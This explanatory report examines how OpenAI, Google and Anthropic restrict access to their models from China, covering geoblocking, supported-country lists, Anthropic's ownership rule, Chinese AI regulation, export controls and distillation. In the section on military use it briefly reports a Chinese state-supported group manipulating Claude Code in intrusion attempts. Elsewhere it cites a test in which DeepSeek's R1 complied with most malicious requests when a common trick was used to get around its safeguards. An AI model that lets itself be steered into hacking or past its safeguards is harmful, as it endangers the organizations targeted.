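# How frontier AI developers limit access to their models from China

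## Why are leading American AI models not officially sold in China?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are known as frontier developers because they train some of the most capable AI models in the world. None of them officially offers its models in mainland China. The developers refuse customers there, and the Chinese government blocks some of their services and regulates any that reach the public. Both the developer and the government restrict access to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, so lifting one set of restrictions would change little while the other remained.

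The developers' refusal is a company limit, which is a restriction on model access that a developer chooses to impose and no law requires. When OpenAI tightened its limit in July 2024, GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* reported that no government on either side of the Pacific had forced the company to do so.

### How people reach a model

Most people use a model through an app or a website. Software companies more often use an API, which lets their own programs send requests to a model running on the developer's computers or a cloud company's. A business can also buy access from a cloud provider such as Google or Microsoft, along with its other computing services. Some developers release open-weight models, meaning they publish the trained parameters, the numbers that make the model work, so that anyone can download and run it.

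When customers use a model through an app, an API or a cloud service, it runs on computers controlled by the developer or its cloud partner. Whoever runs those computers can refuse a customer at sign-up, at payment or at any single request. The simplest method is geoblocking, which means refusing connections that appear to come from a place the developer does not serve. Geoblocking tells the developer little about who is connecting, so some companies add an identity check (also called know-your-customer, or KYC, a term borrowed from banking), in which customers prove who they are with documents or company records. They do this partly because unofficial resellers sell access without the developer's permission, and the developer then sees the reseller's account, not the person typing.

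A developer cannot control who uses a model once people can download it, so one that wants to be able to refuse access has to keep the model's parameters private. Most Chinese labs publish theirs, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). The same article cites a Reuters report that Beijing is reconsidering this approach, and that China's Ministry of Commerce had spent a month in meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and the startup Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their best systems, including some not yet released.

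### The lists that leave China out

Developers publish lists of the countries where they offer their services. OpenAI does this for its API, and any location missing from its list is unsupported. As of mid-2026, the list includes Taiwan but not mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. OpenAI warns that it may block or suspend an account for using the service from an unlisted place or for "offering access" in one, which covers resellers.

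Google has a similar list for its Gemini models, with the same three omissions and with Taiwan again included. It suggests that people in unlisted places try Gemini through Vertex AI, its cloud platform, so they may still be able to use the models. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, attributed its regional restrictions to "legal, regulatory, and security risks" in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), which names China as a place where it does not permit its products. The same announcement introduced an ownership rule, which excludes a company because of who owns or controls it, wherever it operates.

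OpenAI's and Google's lists of supported countries don't include reasons for leaving particular countries out. Only OpenAI lists Afghanistan and only Google lists Venezuela, even though both companies are subject to the same American law, so at least some of the omissions must be the companies' own decisions. This doesn't prove that China's omission is one of them. The order in which the barriers appeared is better evidence on that point.

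### Which barrier came first

OpenAI had a list of supported countries before it released ChatGPT. OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for its API in November of that year and opened sign-up to developers in "supported countries". The announcement does not name the countries, so it does not show whether China was excluded at the time. Within about a week of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, Jiang, in *OpenAI’s latest chatbot is sending Chinese users into a frenzy*, reported from Beijing that the service was officially unavailable in China.

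In early 2023, China had not yet blocked ChatGPT. Ye (2023) reported in *ChatGPT frenzy sweeps China as firms scramble for home-grown options*, published by Reuters on 11 February, that Chinese authorities were not blocking OpenAI or ChatGPT, but that OpenAI was not letting people in mainland China or Hong Kong sign up. Freedom House, an American group that monitors censorship, also described ChatGPT as not yet blocked at that time.

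Over the following weeks, Chinese regulators told Tencent and Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms, according to a Nikkei Asia report that ThePrint relayed. They also told technology companies to report to them before launching similar services. DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace app, deleted a guide to adding a ChatGPT bot to group chats, as South China Morning Post's *ChatGPT ban* noted. The government then blocked network access to ChatGPT. Rest of World (2024) dated the block to 2 March 2023, using GFWeb, a service that continuously tests millions of websites from inside and outside China. Dozens of other chatbots and sites built on ChatGPT's technology became unavailable in the same month.

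OpenAI's refusal came first, by about three months, but the timing does not show why it refused. The company may well have stayed away because it expected trouble with Chinese censors. It told Reuters at the time that conditions in certain countries made access "difficult or impossible" to offer in a way consistent with its mission, which fits that explanation and several others.

### What China blocks

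The network block comes from the Great Firewall, the filtering system that blocks Google, Facebook and many other foreign sites in China. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that tracks outages and shutdowns, says many of the blocks exist because foreign-owned services are unwilling to follow Chinese censorship policy.

China does not block all American AI services equally. Voidly's *AI Services Censorship Report* (2026) analyzed tests collected between 12 and 25 April 2026 by OONI, a project that measures censorship from internet users' own connections. Every test of ChatGPT and Gemini from China failed, while all 14 tests of Claude's website succeeded. Anthropic itself turns Chinese customers away, so the result suggests that its own restriction, rather than a network block, kept Claude out of China that April. However, 14 tests is a small sample and may not represent every Chinese internet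 provider. Voidly also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a privacy tool that people use against network blocks.

The filtering extends to model downloads. In June, Voidly (2026), which distinguished blocking by states from refusals by companies, found that China was one of 16 countries blocking Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weight models. Rest of World had already found that the block began months before Hugging Face reported any problem.

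### Could a developer enter lawfully?

On paper, foreign companies can offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. The governing text is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (unofficial English translation in AGORA, 2023), which seven Chinese government bodies issued in July 2023 and which took effect on 15 August. The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to serve the public in mainland China, and they do not reserve that business for Chinese companies. Article 23 requires foreign investors in such services to follow the foreign-investment laws and all providers to obtain any permits that other laws demand. If a service provided from abroad breaks the rules, Article 20 directs the internet regulator to have the relevant agencies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it.

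The main obstacle is Article 17, which requires a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and its provider to file details of its algorithms with the authorities. The April 2023 draft would have required an assessment of every generative AI service offered to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). The final version is narrower, but it is hard to see how a general chatbot open to anyone could fall outside it.

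Other duties would probably be a greater burden for an American company. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prevent output that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. When they find illegal content, they must stop it, retrain the model and report the matter. They must also explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request. Ye's report describes how two chatbots responded to a question about President Xi Jinping. ChatGPT replied that it had no personal opinions and set out a range of views, while an unofficial ChatGPT bot on the Chinese messaging app WeChat said that the conversation violated the rules. A developer seeking approval would have to build something closer to the WeChat bot.

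The Measures exempt companies and research institutions that use generative AI without offering it to the public. A developer that sold only to Chinese firms for internal work might try to rely on this exemption. But the Measures also cover services provided through an API, so its case would be much weaker once a customer put the model into a public product. A lawful route also doesn't mean that the regulator would approve an American frontier model, even one that met every requirement.

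### Export controls, the 1260H list and distillation

Export controls are legal restrictions on sending goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons. In the United States, the Commerce Department does most of the enforcement. The controls can apply even when nothing crosses a border. If a company in California releases controlled technology to a foreign national in its own office, the law treats this as a "deemed export". The main US AI controls on China cover chips. Export controls suit model access less well, because the customer receives answers while the model stays where it is. The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026), summarizing a Financial Times investigation, reported that current controls target particular entities and locations rather than the technology itself. Sales of model access to Chinese companies' units in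 Singapore therefore broke no US law. The government can still act quickly to restrict access. In June 2026, it issued a directive that cut non-Americans off from Anthropic's latest models. Lo (2026), in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, thought this would mostly promote Chinese alternatives.

The 1260H list, which Congress ordered and which dates from 2021, names companies that the Pentagon considers linked to China's military. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba, the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD, bringing the total to 188, according to ABC News' *Pentagon adds tech giant Alibaba, electric car maker BYD to Chinese military* (2026). The Pentagon said it listed Alibaba because the company was affiliated with China's industry ministry; Alibaba denied military ties and threatened to sue, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense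 Contracts June 30* (2026). Press accounts often overstate the list's effect by calling it a blacklist. A listed company cannot win US defense contracts, and its reputation may suffer, but Ynetnews' *Pentagon targets Alibaba, Baidu and BYD over alleged China military ties* (2026) notes that listing imposes no formal sanctions. The company can still do business in the United States, and an American developer may sell to it unless another rule forbids the sale.

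Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The trainer puts many questions to the stronger model and adjusts the weaker one until it gives similar answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to get smaller, cheaper versions. It also works on a competitor's model because it requires only the model's answers, not its parameters. Access matters so much in the dispute over China because a customer who can ask enough questions may be able to reproduce some of the model's ability. In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic named distillation as one way Chinese-controlled companies could use Claude to advance their own AI.

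### Timeline

- 2 March 2023: China blocks ChatGPT's domain, by Rest of World's dating.
- 15 August 2023: China's Interim Measures on generative AI take effect.
- 9 July 2024: OpenAI begins stricter blocking of API traffic from unsupported countries, the date it had announced in Caixin Global's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024).
- 4 September 2025: Anthropic bars companies under Chinese control, wherever they operate.
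- 8 June 2026: The Pentagon adds Alibaba and Baidu to the 1260H list.
- June 2026: A US directive cuts non-Americans off from Anthropic's latest models; one of them, Fable 5, returns worldwide on 1 July, according to Anthropic.
- Early July 2026: Reuters reports that Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models.
- 10 July 2026: OpenAI and Google have confirmed supplying Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, reports Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*.

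## What reasons do the developers give?

Anthropic has explained its limit on Chinese customers at greater length than OpenAI or Google. In its statement of 4 September 2025, which introduced the ownership rule, Anthropic made five arguments without separating them. They need to be considered separately because they rest on different evidence, and some would justify much less than the rule Anthropic adopted.

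### Chinese law can compel companies to cooperate

Anthropic starts from the claim that laws can force companies under Chinese control to share data or help the intelligence services, regardless of where the companies operate or what their staff want. Anthropic does not name a law in its statement, but American officials who make this argument usually mean China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organizations, but lawyers disagree about how much this protects companies in practice.

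A narrower Chinese regulation, on reporting software vulnerabilities, is more directly relevant to AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, concludes that if a Chinese lab had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit software flaws on its own, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, attacks most of the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* but grants this claim "some validity" because of the reporting rules. He adds that, according to one study, the rules leave unclear which companies they cover and how serious a flaw must be to require reporting.

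If Chinese law works this way, Anthropic has a reason to consider who owns a customer as well as where it is located, because a parent company in Hangzhou can pass a state order on to its subsidiary in Singapore. It is less clear what the Chinese state would gain. A customer has its own data, which the state could demand anyway, and the answers Claude has given it, but not Claude's parameters or other customers' conversations. The legal argument therefore matters only if those answers, or the products built with them, are valuable to the state.

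Critics object that this treats every private Chinese company as an arm of the state because of what the state could order it to do, not because of anything it has done. RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, asked about the rule, said he was not familiar with the case but that China opposed the "politicisation, instrumentalisation, and weaponisation" of technology and trade. Anthropic had already argued in its statement that the problem is the law, and that the good intentions of a company's staff can't remove it.

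That is a fair reply, but a foreign government could use it against Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company drop two limits on military use of Claude, on mass domestic surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons. He made the threat public and refused. A Chinese executive would probably be much less free to do either. Even so, one reaction quoted in ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* was that idealists like Anthropic are "destined to be crushed under the wheels of power."

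### Claude could end up serving the military

Anthropic argues that Chinese companies get Claude through foreign subsidiaries, and that what they build with it then reaches China's military or intelligence services.

Decent evidence supports the first link. Anthropic says it has seen this among its own users, and The Decoder cites a Financial Times report that a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore are used to get around controls and acquire American technology. Amodei also said in his statement that some of the firms Anthropic cut off were on the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese Military Companies, but he did not name the firms.

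The second link is weaker. Anthropic points out that China's military already buys commercial Chinese AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. This shows that the military wants commercial AI, but not that any Claude customer has supplied the military. The military also has less need of Claude if it can use DeepSeek.

The clearest reported case of Chinese state use of Claude is a hacking campaign that Anthropic described to investors before its shares went on sale. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic said it had determined with "high confidence" in September 2025 that a Chinese state-supported group had manipulated Claude Code, its programming tool, while trying to break into about 30 organizations. A few of the attempts succeeded. Zhou stresses that the attribution is Anthropic's own. Even if it is right, an ownership rule does little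 to stop people who hide who they are.

Ding also doubts that commercial AI would reach the Chinese military as quickly as Anthropic suggests. The company says a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years". Ding traces that claim to a discussion of the war in Ukraine, and responds that electricity took decades to change armed forces and did so mostly through communications and logistics. In his own research, he found that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and personnel between civilian and military industry.

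The military argument alone would justify refusing only companies with known military ties. Anthropic's case for refusing all Chinese-owned companies also depends on the legal argument, because a company with no military customers today could receive an order tomorrow.

### Customers could become competitors

Anthropic also warned about copying and ordinary competition. It said Chinese-controlled companies could use Claude to improve their own AI, through distillation and similar techniques, and to compete worldwide with "trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies.

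In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying its models through distillation on an industrial scale. According to Zhou's summary, it told investors that copying could make its products less distinctive and let competitors sell similar ones at lower prices. It also warned that a copy could have Claude's abilities without its safety controls, and that copying could raise national security concerns.

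All this would justify banning distillation and watching for it by anyone, since an American startup can train on Claude's answers too. To justify excluding customers by the nationality of their owners, Anthropic needs another reason, perhaps that its contracts are hard to enforce in China or that a stronger Chinese model is a danger in itself. Ding questions whether Anthropic is the right company to complain, because it recently settled claims over half a million pirated books for $1.5 billion, but that has no bearing on whether the copying happens.

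The competition argument is plausible, because software companies that use a good coding model can build products faster, and some of those products will compete with American ones. But this is an economic argument, and it would justify refusing any strong foreign competitor, including a Korean or French one. Anthropic relies on the word "trusted" to turn it into a security argument but doesn't define the word in the statement.

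Refusing Chinese customers also sends them to Chinese developers. Within hours of the news, the Chinese startup Zhipu (now Z.ai) released a toolkit for moving from Claude to its own model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. Zhipu offered 20 million free tokens (the small units of text that models process and developers bill for) and charged a fraction of Claude's price. Alibaba made a similar offer to OpenAI's Chinese customers in 2024. The limit may therefore help Claude's Chinese competitors even as it holds back the Chinese companies that use Claude.

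### Democracies should lead

Anthropic's broadest argument is that advanced AI should "serve US and allied strategic interests" and support democratic values. The September statement asserts this in a few lines, and *2028* supports it by arguing that whoever builds the most capable systems will shape the rules for using them. It adds that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove that need. Anthropic cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition with biometric data and monitoring of communications. The company says its concern is with the Communist Party and that it does not seek to undermine the Chinese people.

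The paper also argues that a close race would pressure companies on both sides to release models without proper safety precautions and make governments hesitant to regulate. Anthropic considers Chinese labs less careful already, noting that only 3 of 13 leading ones had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

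Anthropic's leaders have argued along these lines for some time. In a January 2025 essay, which Ding quotes, Amodei wrote that even if the two countries' AI were equally good, China could probably direct more talent and money to military uses and might "take a commanding lead on the global stage". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) linked the ownership rule to Amodei's public support for technological sanctions on China. Chhabra (2025), who leads Anthropic's national security policy, told a Senate committee in December 2025 that the Chinese leadership "knows where it is behind" and was mobilizing vast resources to catch up. This consistency suggests that the executives believe the argument, but it isn't evidence that they are right.

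Ding thinks the paper offers a false choice between American leadership and authoritarian rule everywhere. He argues that China could keep pace in AI without entrenching repression in other countries, just as the internet failed to bring democracy to China or Russia. He also does not accept that AI is splitting into an American and a Chinese system, since Perplexity, an American AI search company, lets its subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. He cites a theoretical model of AI races in which adding competitors reduces safety when capability is low but can improve it when capability is high.

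Much of this disagreement is about speed. Ding reasons from earlier technologies, which took decades to spread. If AI systems increasingly build their own successors, as Anthropic expects, a one-year lead could matter far more than it did with electricity. A reader commented under Ding's essay that he had dismissed this possibility too quickly. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads the company's later filing as making self-improving AI the core of its plan.

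Even if Anthropic is right about all of this, its argument supports limits on chips more directly than limits on customers. *2028* calls computing power the most important ingredient of AI development, and says Chinese labs stay close behind by exploiting gaps in the chip controls and distilling American models. A Chinese-owned bank that uses Claude to summarize contracts does neither. Refusing the bank might slow the spread of AI through China's economy, which Anthropic also counts as a front in the competition, but the bank can switch to a Chinese model. Another front is getting the rest of the world to run on American AI, and turning away Chinese-owned companies in Singapore or London works against that.

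### What the other companies have said

OpenAI has endorsed parts of this reasoning but has not applied it to its customers in the same way. When it explained its refusals to Reuters in 2023, it did not mention security. In July 2024, the month OpenAI began stricter blocking, its chief executive Sam Altman published an article in the Washington Post about what governments should do, which presented a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian alternative. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek was "state-controlled" and that the Communist Party could compel it to manipulate its models. This applies Anthropic's legal argument about Chinese customers to a Chinese supplier. Yet OpenAI has supplied the Singapore units of large Chinese technology companies.

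Part of the difference may be how readily each company talks about danger. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) included a Financial Times count of words in official statements, articles and social media posts from that year. Five of every thousand words from Anthropic and Amodei concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. The count covered AI risk in general, so it doesn't measure how much either company talks about China.

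Google's list of supported places gives no reasons, but in a company blog post of February 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika also argued that democracies should lead in AI development. Google has supplied units of the kind Anthropic refuses to serve, so a developer can evidently hold this view and still sell to them.

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud. When OpenAI tightened its limit on access from China in 2024, Microsoft said its service for customers there had not changed, which suggests it did not consider itself bound by OpenAI's reasons.

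Meta has argued against this approach. In a July 2024 essay, when Meta was releasing its Llama models as open-weight, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that closing models to keep them from China would not work and would only put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage. He expected China to steal closed models anyway, while American startups and universities lost access to them. His argument applies best to stolen parameters, since refusing API access can still put a customer at a disadvantage. Zuckerberg also had a commercial reason to favor openness, because Meta did not make its money by selling access to models.

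### Is it self-interest?

Chinese commentators tend to see a commercial motive behind Anthropic's arguments. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, makes the charge in its title. *Anthropic’s record $81.3 billion IPO triggers public doubts over safety* (Ma, 2026), in the Global Times, also state-run, quotes an open letter by American critics who accused Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". The quoted passage is about safety pledges and does not mention China. Still, a company that sells expensive closed models has an obvious interest in holding back rivals that give theirs away.

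Against this, Anthropic points to the revenue it gave up. An executive told the Financial Times in September 2025 that the ownership rule would affect revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", as RTÉ reported. In his February 2026 statement, Amodei put the figure at "several hundred million dollars" and said the company had acted against its short-term interest. Both figures come from Anthropic, and neither comes with a time period.

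When Anthropic adopted the rule, its revenue was running at over $5 billion a year, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, so a loss of $200 million to $300 million would have been 4 to 6 percent. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in $16.8 billion a quarter, as Mowshowitz notes, and at that pace the same loss would be less than half a percent of annual revenue. However, sales to Chinese-owned companies would probably have grown as well, so the rule may cost more today than it did at first. RTÉ quoted Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with long experience in China, who expected a modest effect because American providers already faced barriers there and many Chinese groups had chosen local models.

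A loss of this size makes it less likely that Anthropic adopted the rule for quick profit, but the company may still benefit in the longer term. The limit may protect Claude from copying, and it may improve Anthropic's standing in Washington. Amodei mentioned the lost revenue near the top of his statement on the Pentagon dispute, as evidence that the company had put national security ahead of money. According to ChinaTalk, President Trump still barred Anthropic from federal contracts within days.

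In October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus as part of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company must submit before selling shares to the public. According to Zhou, the company warned investors that future laws or orders could stop it from serving customers and users connected to China, which could shrink its market. China might respond by restricting American models. Anthropic also warned that failing to keep foreign state actors away from its technology, or appearing to fail, could bring regulatory action and lose it business, and it admitted that outsiders had got around its controls.

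In 2025 Anthropic presented its refusal of Chinese-owned customers as a matter of principle. A year later it told investors there was a risk that the government might make it give up customers linked to China. These statements are compatible, since a law could exclude more customers than Anthropic's own rule does, and a company has to list in its prospectus almost anything that could hurt the business. But the warning about foreign state actors means that Anthropic now also has a financial reason to keep such users out. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each reason contributes to the restriction.

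Anthropic's legal form gives it more freedom than most companies have to turn down revenue. It is a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A company owned by its co-founders will also hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. The 2025 statement refers to American and allied interests, but Anthropic argues that humanity benefits when democracies lead. The limit is consistent with the stated purpose only if that argument is right.

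### Users, researchers and staff

Whatever its motive, the limit also affects people with no connection to the Chinese state. An AI safety researcher in Shanghai is barred from opening a Claude account, just as an arms manufacturer is. People who live with censorship lose a chatbot that might discuss their leaders freely, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's professed respect for the Chinese people.

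The developers could reply that Beijing would block an uncensored chatbot anyway, as it blocked ChatGPT, and it probably would. But Claude's website was still unblocked in the April 2026 tests, so Anthropic's refusal may make a real difference to these users.

Anthropic says it supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and expects them to go best when the United States is well ahead. Ding replies that tighter chip controls would damage this cooperation. Limits on access could also damage it, since Chinese researchers can hardly check an American developer's safety claims without being allowed to use its models.

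Some of Anthropic's staff have objected too. The best-documented case is Yao Shunyu, a physicist who joined the company in October 2024 and worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He left in September 2025, the month of the statement, and joined Google DeepMind on 29 September. Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics)* (2026) confirms that he gave Anthropic's stance on China as a reason for leaving and was still at DeepMind in June 2026. It also distinguishes him from an AI researcher of the same name at Tencent.

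In a blog post about the move, Yao wrote that Anthropic's "anti-China statements" made up about 40 percent of his reason for leaving. He singled out the description of China as an "adversarial nation", which he thought most people at Anthropic would disagree with. One departure can't show how other Chinese employees felt. Google doesn't offer Gemini in mainland China either, so Yao seems to have objected more to how Anthropic talked about China than to its refusal to sell there.

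## Who is shut out, and how do the companies' rules differ?

Anthropic refuses to serve a Beijing company wherever its staff work, so a British citizen in the company's London office may not use Claude. A Chinese citizen who works for a British bank in London may use it, and OpenAI might serve both people.

The outcomes differ because the developers check different things. A developer can look at where the user is, who owns the customer, the user's nationality, or what the user does with the model.

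Location is the easiest to check, since the developer can see roughly where a connection comes from and which country issued the payment card. But a location test misses a Chinese company's foreign offices and shuts out a Danish student in Shanghai. An ownership test covers the foreign offices, but the developer has to find out who holds a customer's shares, and many countries don't make that public. A nationality test requires checking passports. It would exclude Chinese emigrants who work for American companies but admit a Canadian who works for a Chinese arms manufacturer. A use test disregards who the customer is and most directly targets the harms that developers say they fear, but the developer sees only the requests and answers, not what the customer does with the answers.

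### The rules side by side

The table shows which tests six American companies apply. "Not confirmed" does not mean that a company has no such rule.

| Company | Mainland China | Hong Kong | Macau | Chinese-owned customer elsewhere | User's nationality | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No access | No access | No access | No access if owners in an unsupported place hold a majority or control it | Not in its published rules; some users report refusals after showing a passport | Bans weapons work, surveillance, and unauthorized distillation and resale |
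| OpenAI | No access | No access | No access | Some have access | No published test known | Monitors for misuse, including distillation |
| Google | Not on the Gemini list | Not on the Gemini list, but Google says it offers services there | Not on the Gemini list | Some have access | Not confirmed | Bans distillation |
| Microsoft | Cloud customers kept access in 2024; current rule not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Has a code of conduct for AI services |
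| Meta (Llama 4 license, 2025) | No bar | No bar | No bar | No bar, but the largest companies need permission | No bar | Bans military use and espionage |
| xAI | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Bans work on weapons of mass destruction |

The entries for Anthropic and OpenAI are the best supported, because both companies publish country lists and Anthropic also publishes its ownership rule. As of April 2026, Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* matches OpenAI's list on mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, and both lists include Singapore.

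Meta's terms differ from the other companies'. Its license for Llama 4, a family of open-weight models released in April 2025, has a geographic exclusion for the European Union, not China. People who live in the EU and companies based there get no rights to the models that process images. The license also requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which applies to Tencent, the owner of WeChat, as well as Apple and Google. Meta even lets licensees train other models on Llama's outputs, provided they put "Llama" in the new model's name.

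xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, has an acceptable use policy that applies to everyone. That policy alone doesn't decide whether a Chinese-owned company can become a customer.

### Where the user is

OpenAI restricts access based on where people are when they connect, not where they normally live. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, updated in early December 2026, warns customers from supported countries that they may have trouble logging in while traveling in an unsupported one. Some still have trouble after they return home. OpenAI also blocks customers who use a payment method from outside its supported countries, so a person in Singapore with only a mainland Chinese bank card could also be blocked.

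Accounts of Anthropic's location test differ. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) describes it as excluding people "physically located" in an unsupported region, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) refers to residence. A Guangzhou resident on holiday in Paris would pass the test as Meduza describes it but might fail one based on residence.

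The developers' lists of supported regions leave out Hong Kong and Macau as well as the mainland. A developer that added the mainland would still face a Chinese block. But the Great Firewall does not cover Hong Kong or Macau, and China's rules for generative AI apply to services for the mainland public, so if a developer added Hong Kong, people there could probably start using the service the same day.

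The lists include no explanation for why the two territories are missing. One possible reason is that in 2020 the US Commerce Department stopped treating Hong Kong as a separate destination for export licenses. But that change applied to controlled goods and technology, and no law requires a developer to extend it to a chatbot.

Google's list of places where Gemini is available omits Hong Kong, but Google told the Financial Times in July 2026 that its services were available there, according to The News International. The two statements probably cover different products. The list applies to Gemini as Google sells it directly to individuals and developers, and Google directs people in unlisted places to its cloud platform.

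### Anthropic's ownership rule

On 4 September 2025, Anthropic introduced a rule prohibiting organizations whose "ownership structures subject them to control from jurisdictions" where the company does not permit its products, regardless of where the organizations operate. This includes entities "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions."

The test is therefore control, and majority ownership is one form of it. A Chinese company that owns 45 percent of a Singapore firm and can appoint most of its directors would probably control it. Press accounts that give only the 50 percent figure make the rule sound narrower and more mechanical than it is.

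The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* called the ban the first policy of its kind from a major US AI company. The headline lists the four countries that Washington treats as adversaries, but Anthropic's wording covers every unsupported region. Anthropic's April 2026 list of supported countries omits 13 that OpenAI serves, among them Ethiopia, Myanmar, Nicaragua and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Read literally, the rule would exclude a Kenyan software company owned by an Ethiopian bank. It would also exclude the Singapore branch of an insurer headquartered in Hong Kong, even if most of the insurer's shareholders were British.

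Headquarters can also matter more than shareholders when a company is based in China but mostly owned by investors elsewhere. ByteDance, the Beijing company behind TikTok, has said that global investors own about 60 percent of it. That doesn't exempt its subsidiaries, because their parent is headquartered in China.

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced new wording for its policies, effective 12 November. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) described most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules, but many readers in Russia, also an unsupported country, took them for a new ban. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) reported in its headline that Anthropic had tightened access for Russian companies. The article linked the change to the coming share sale, though it also mentioned that Anthropic called it a clarification.

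Meduza checked the archived versions of Anthropic's Supported Regions Policy, which contains both the country list and the ownership rule, and found the November version identical to the one dated 12 May. The archived text is better evidence than the headlines, and it shows that any change in November did not affect which customers were excluded.

According to Meduza's summary, the policy excludes people in unsupported regions, companies registered there and their employees abroad, and companies in which people or organizations from those regions directly or indirectly hold a controlling stake. Kommersant adds that the employees' citizenship makes no difference. Neither outlet says whether someone who works for a Beijing company in London may open an account for personal use.

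The policy goes further in one respect than the September 2025 announcement, whose 50 percent sentence counted only companies as owners. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) describes the November rule as counting both people and organizations. The May version was the same, so individuals must have counted by May at the latest.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make the Supported Regions Policy part of the contract customers accept when they sign up. A business that conceals a Chinese parent company is therefore in breach even if it does nothing harmful with Claude.

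### A worked example

If a Beijing firm owns 60 percent of a Dutch holding company, which owns 70 percent of a software firm in Singapore, does the Beijing firm "indirectly" own more than half of the Singapore firm?

One way to answer is to multiply the stakes. The Beijing firm owns 60 percent of the holding company, which owns 70 percent of the Singapore firm, so the Beijing firm's interest in the Singapore firm is 42 percent. That is under the threshold, and Anthropic may serve the Singapore firm. The other way is to check who holds the majority at each link. The Beijing firm has a majority of the holding company, so the holding company's entire 70 percent stake counts as Chinese, and Anthropic must refuse the Singapore firm.

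The Beijing firm can choose the holding company's directors, who can choose the Singapore firm's. Counting majority links captures this control, while multiplying the ownership stakes measures how much of the Singapore firm's profit would eventually reach Beijing. Counting links fits the rule's purpose much better, because Anthropic says it worries that Chinese law can compel a parent company to pass on the state's demands.

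Anthropic doesn't say how to calculate the percentage, but its general sentence about control excludes the Singapore firm whatever the result, unless an unusual agreement stops the Beijing firm from using its majority.

The holding company's location can also determine eligibility. If the holding company were headquartered in Hong Kong, the Singapore firm would be 70 percent owned by a company in an unsupported region, and nobody would need to trace the ownership to Beijing. Many Chinese groups, including Alibaba and Tencent, have a parent company registered in the Cayman Islands, which Anthropic's April list doesn't mention either. On a strict reading, every company registered there would be ineligible, including those with no Chinese owners. But Anthropic may well count the islands, a British territory, as part of the United Kingdom.

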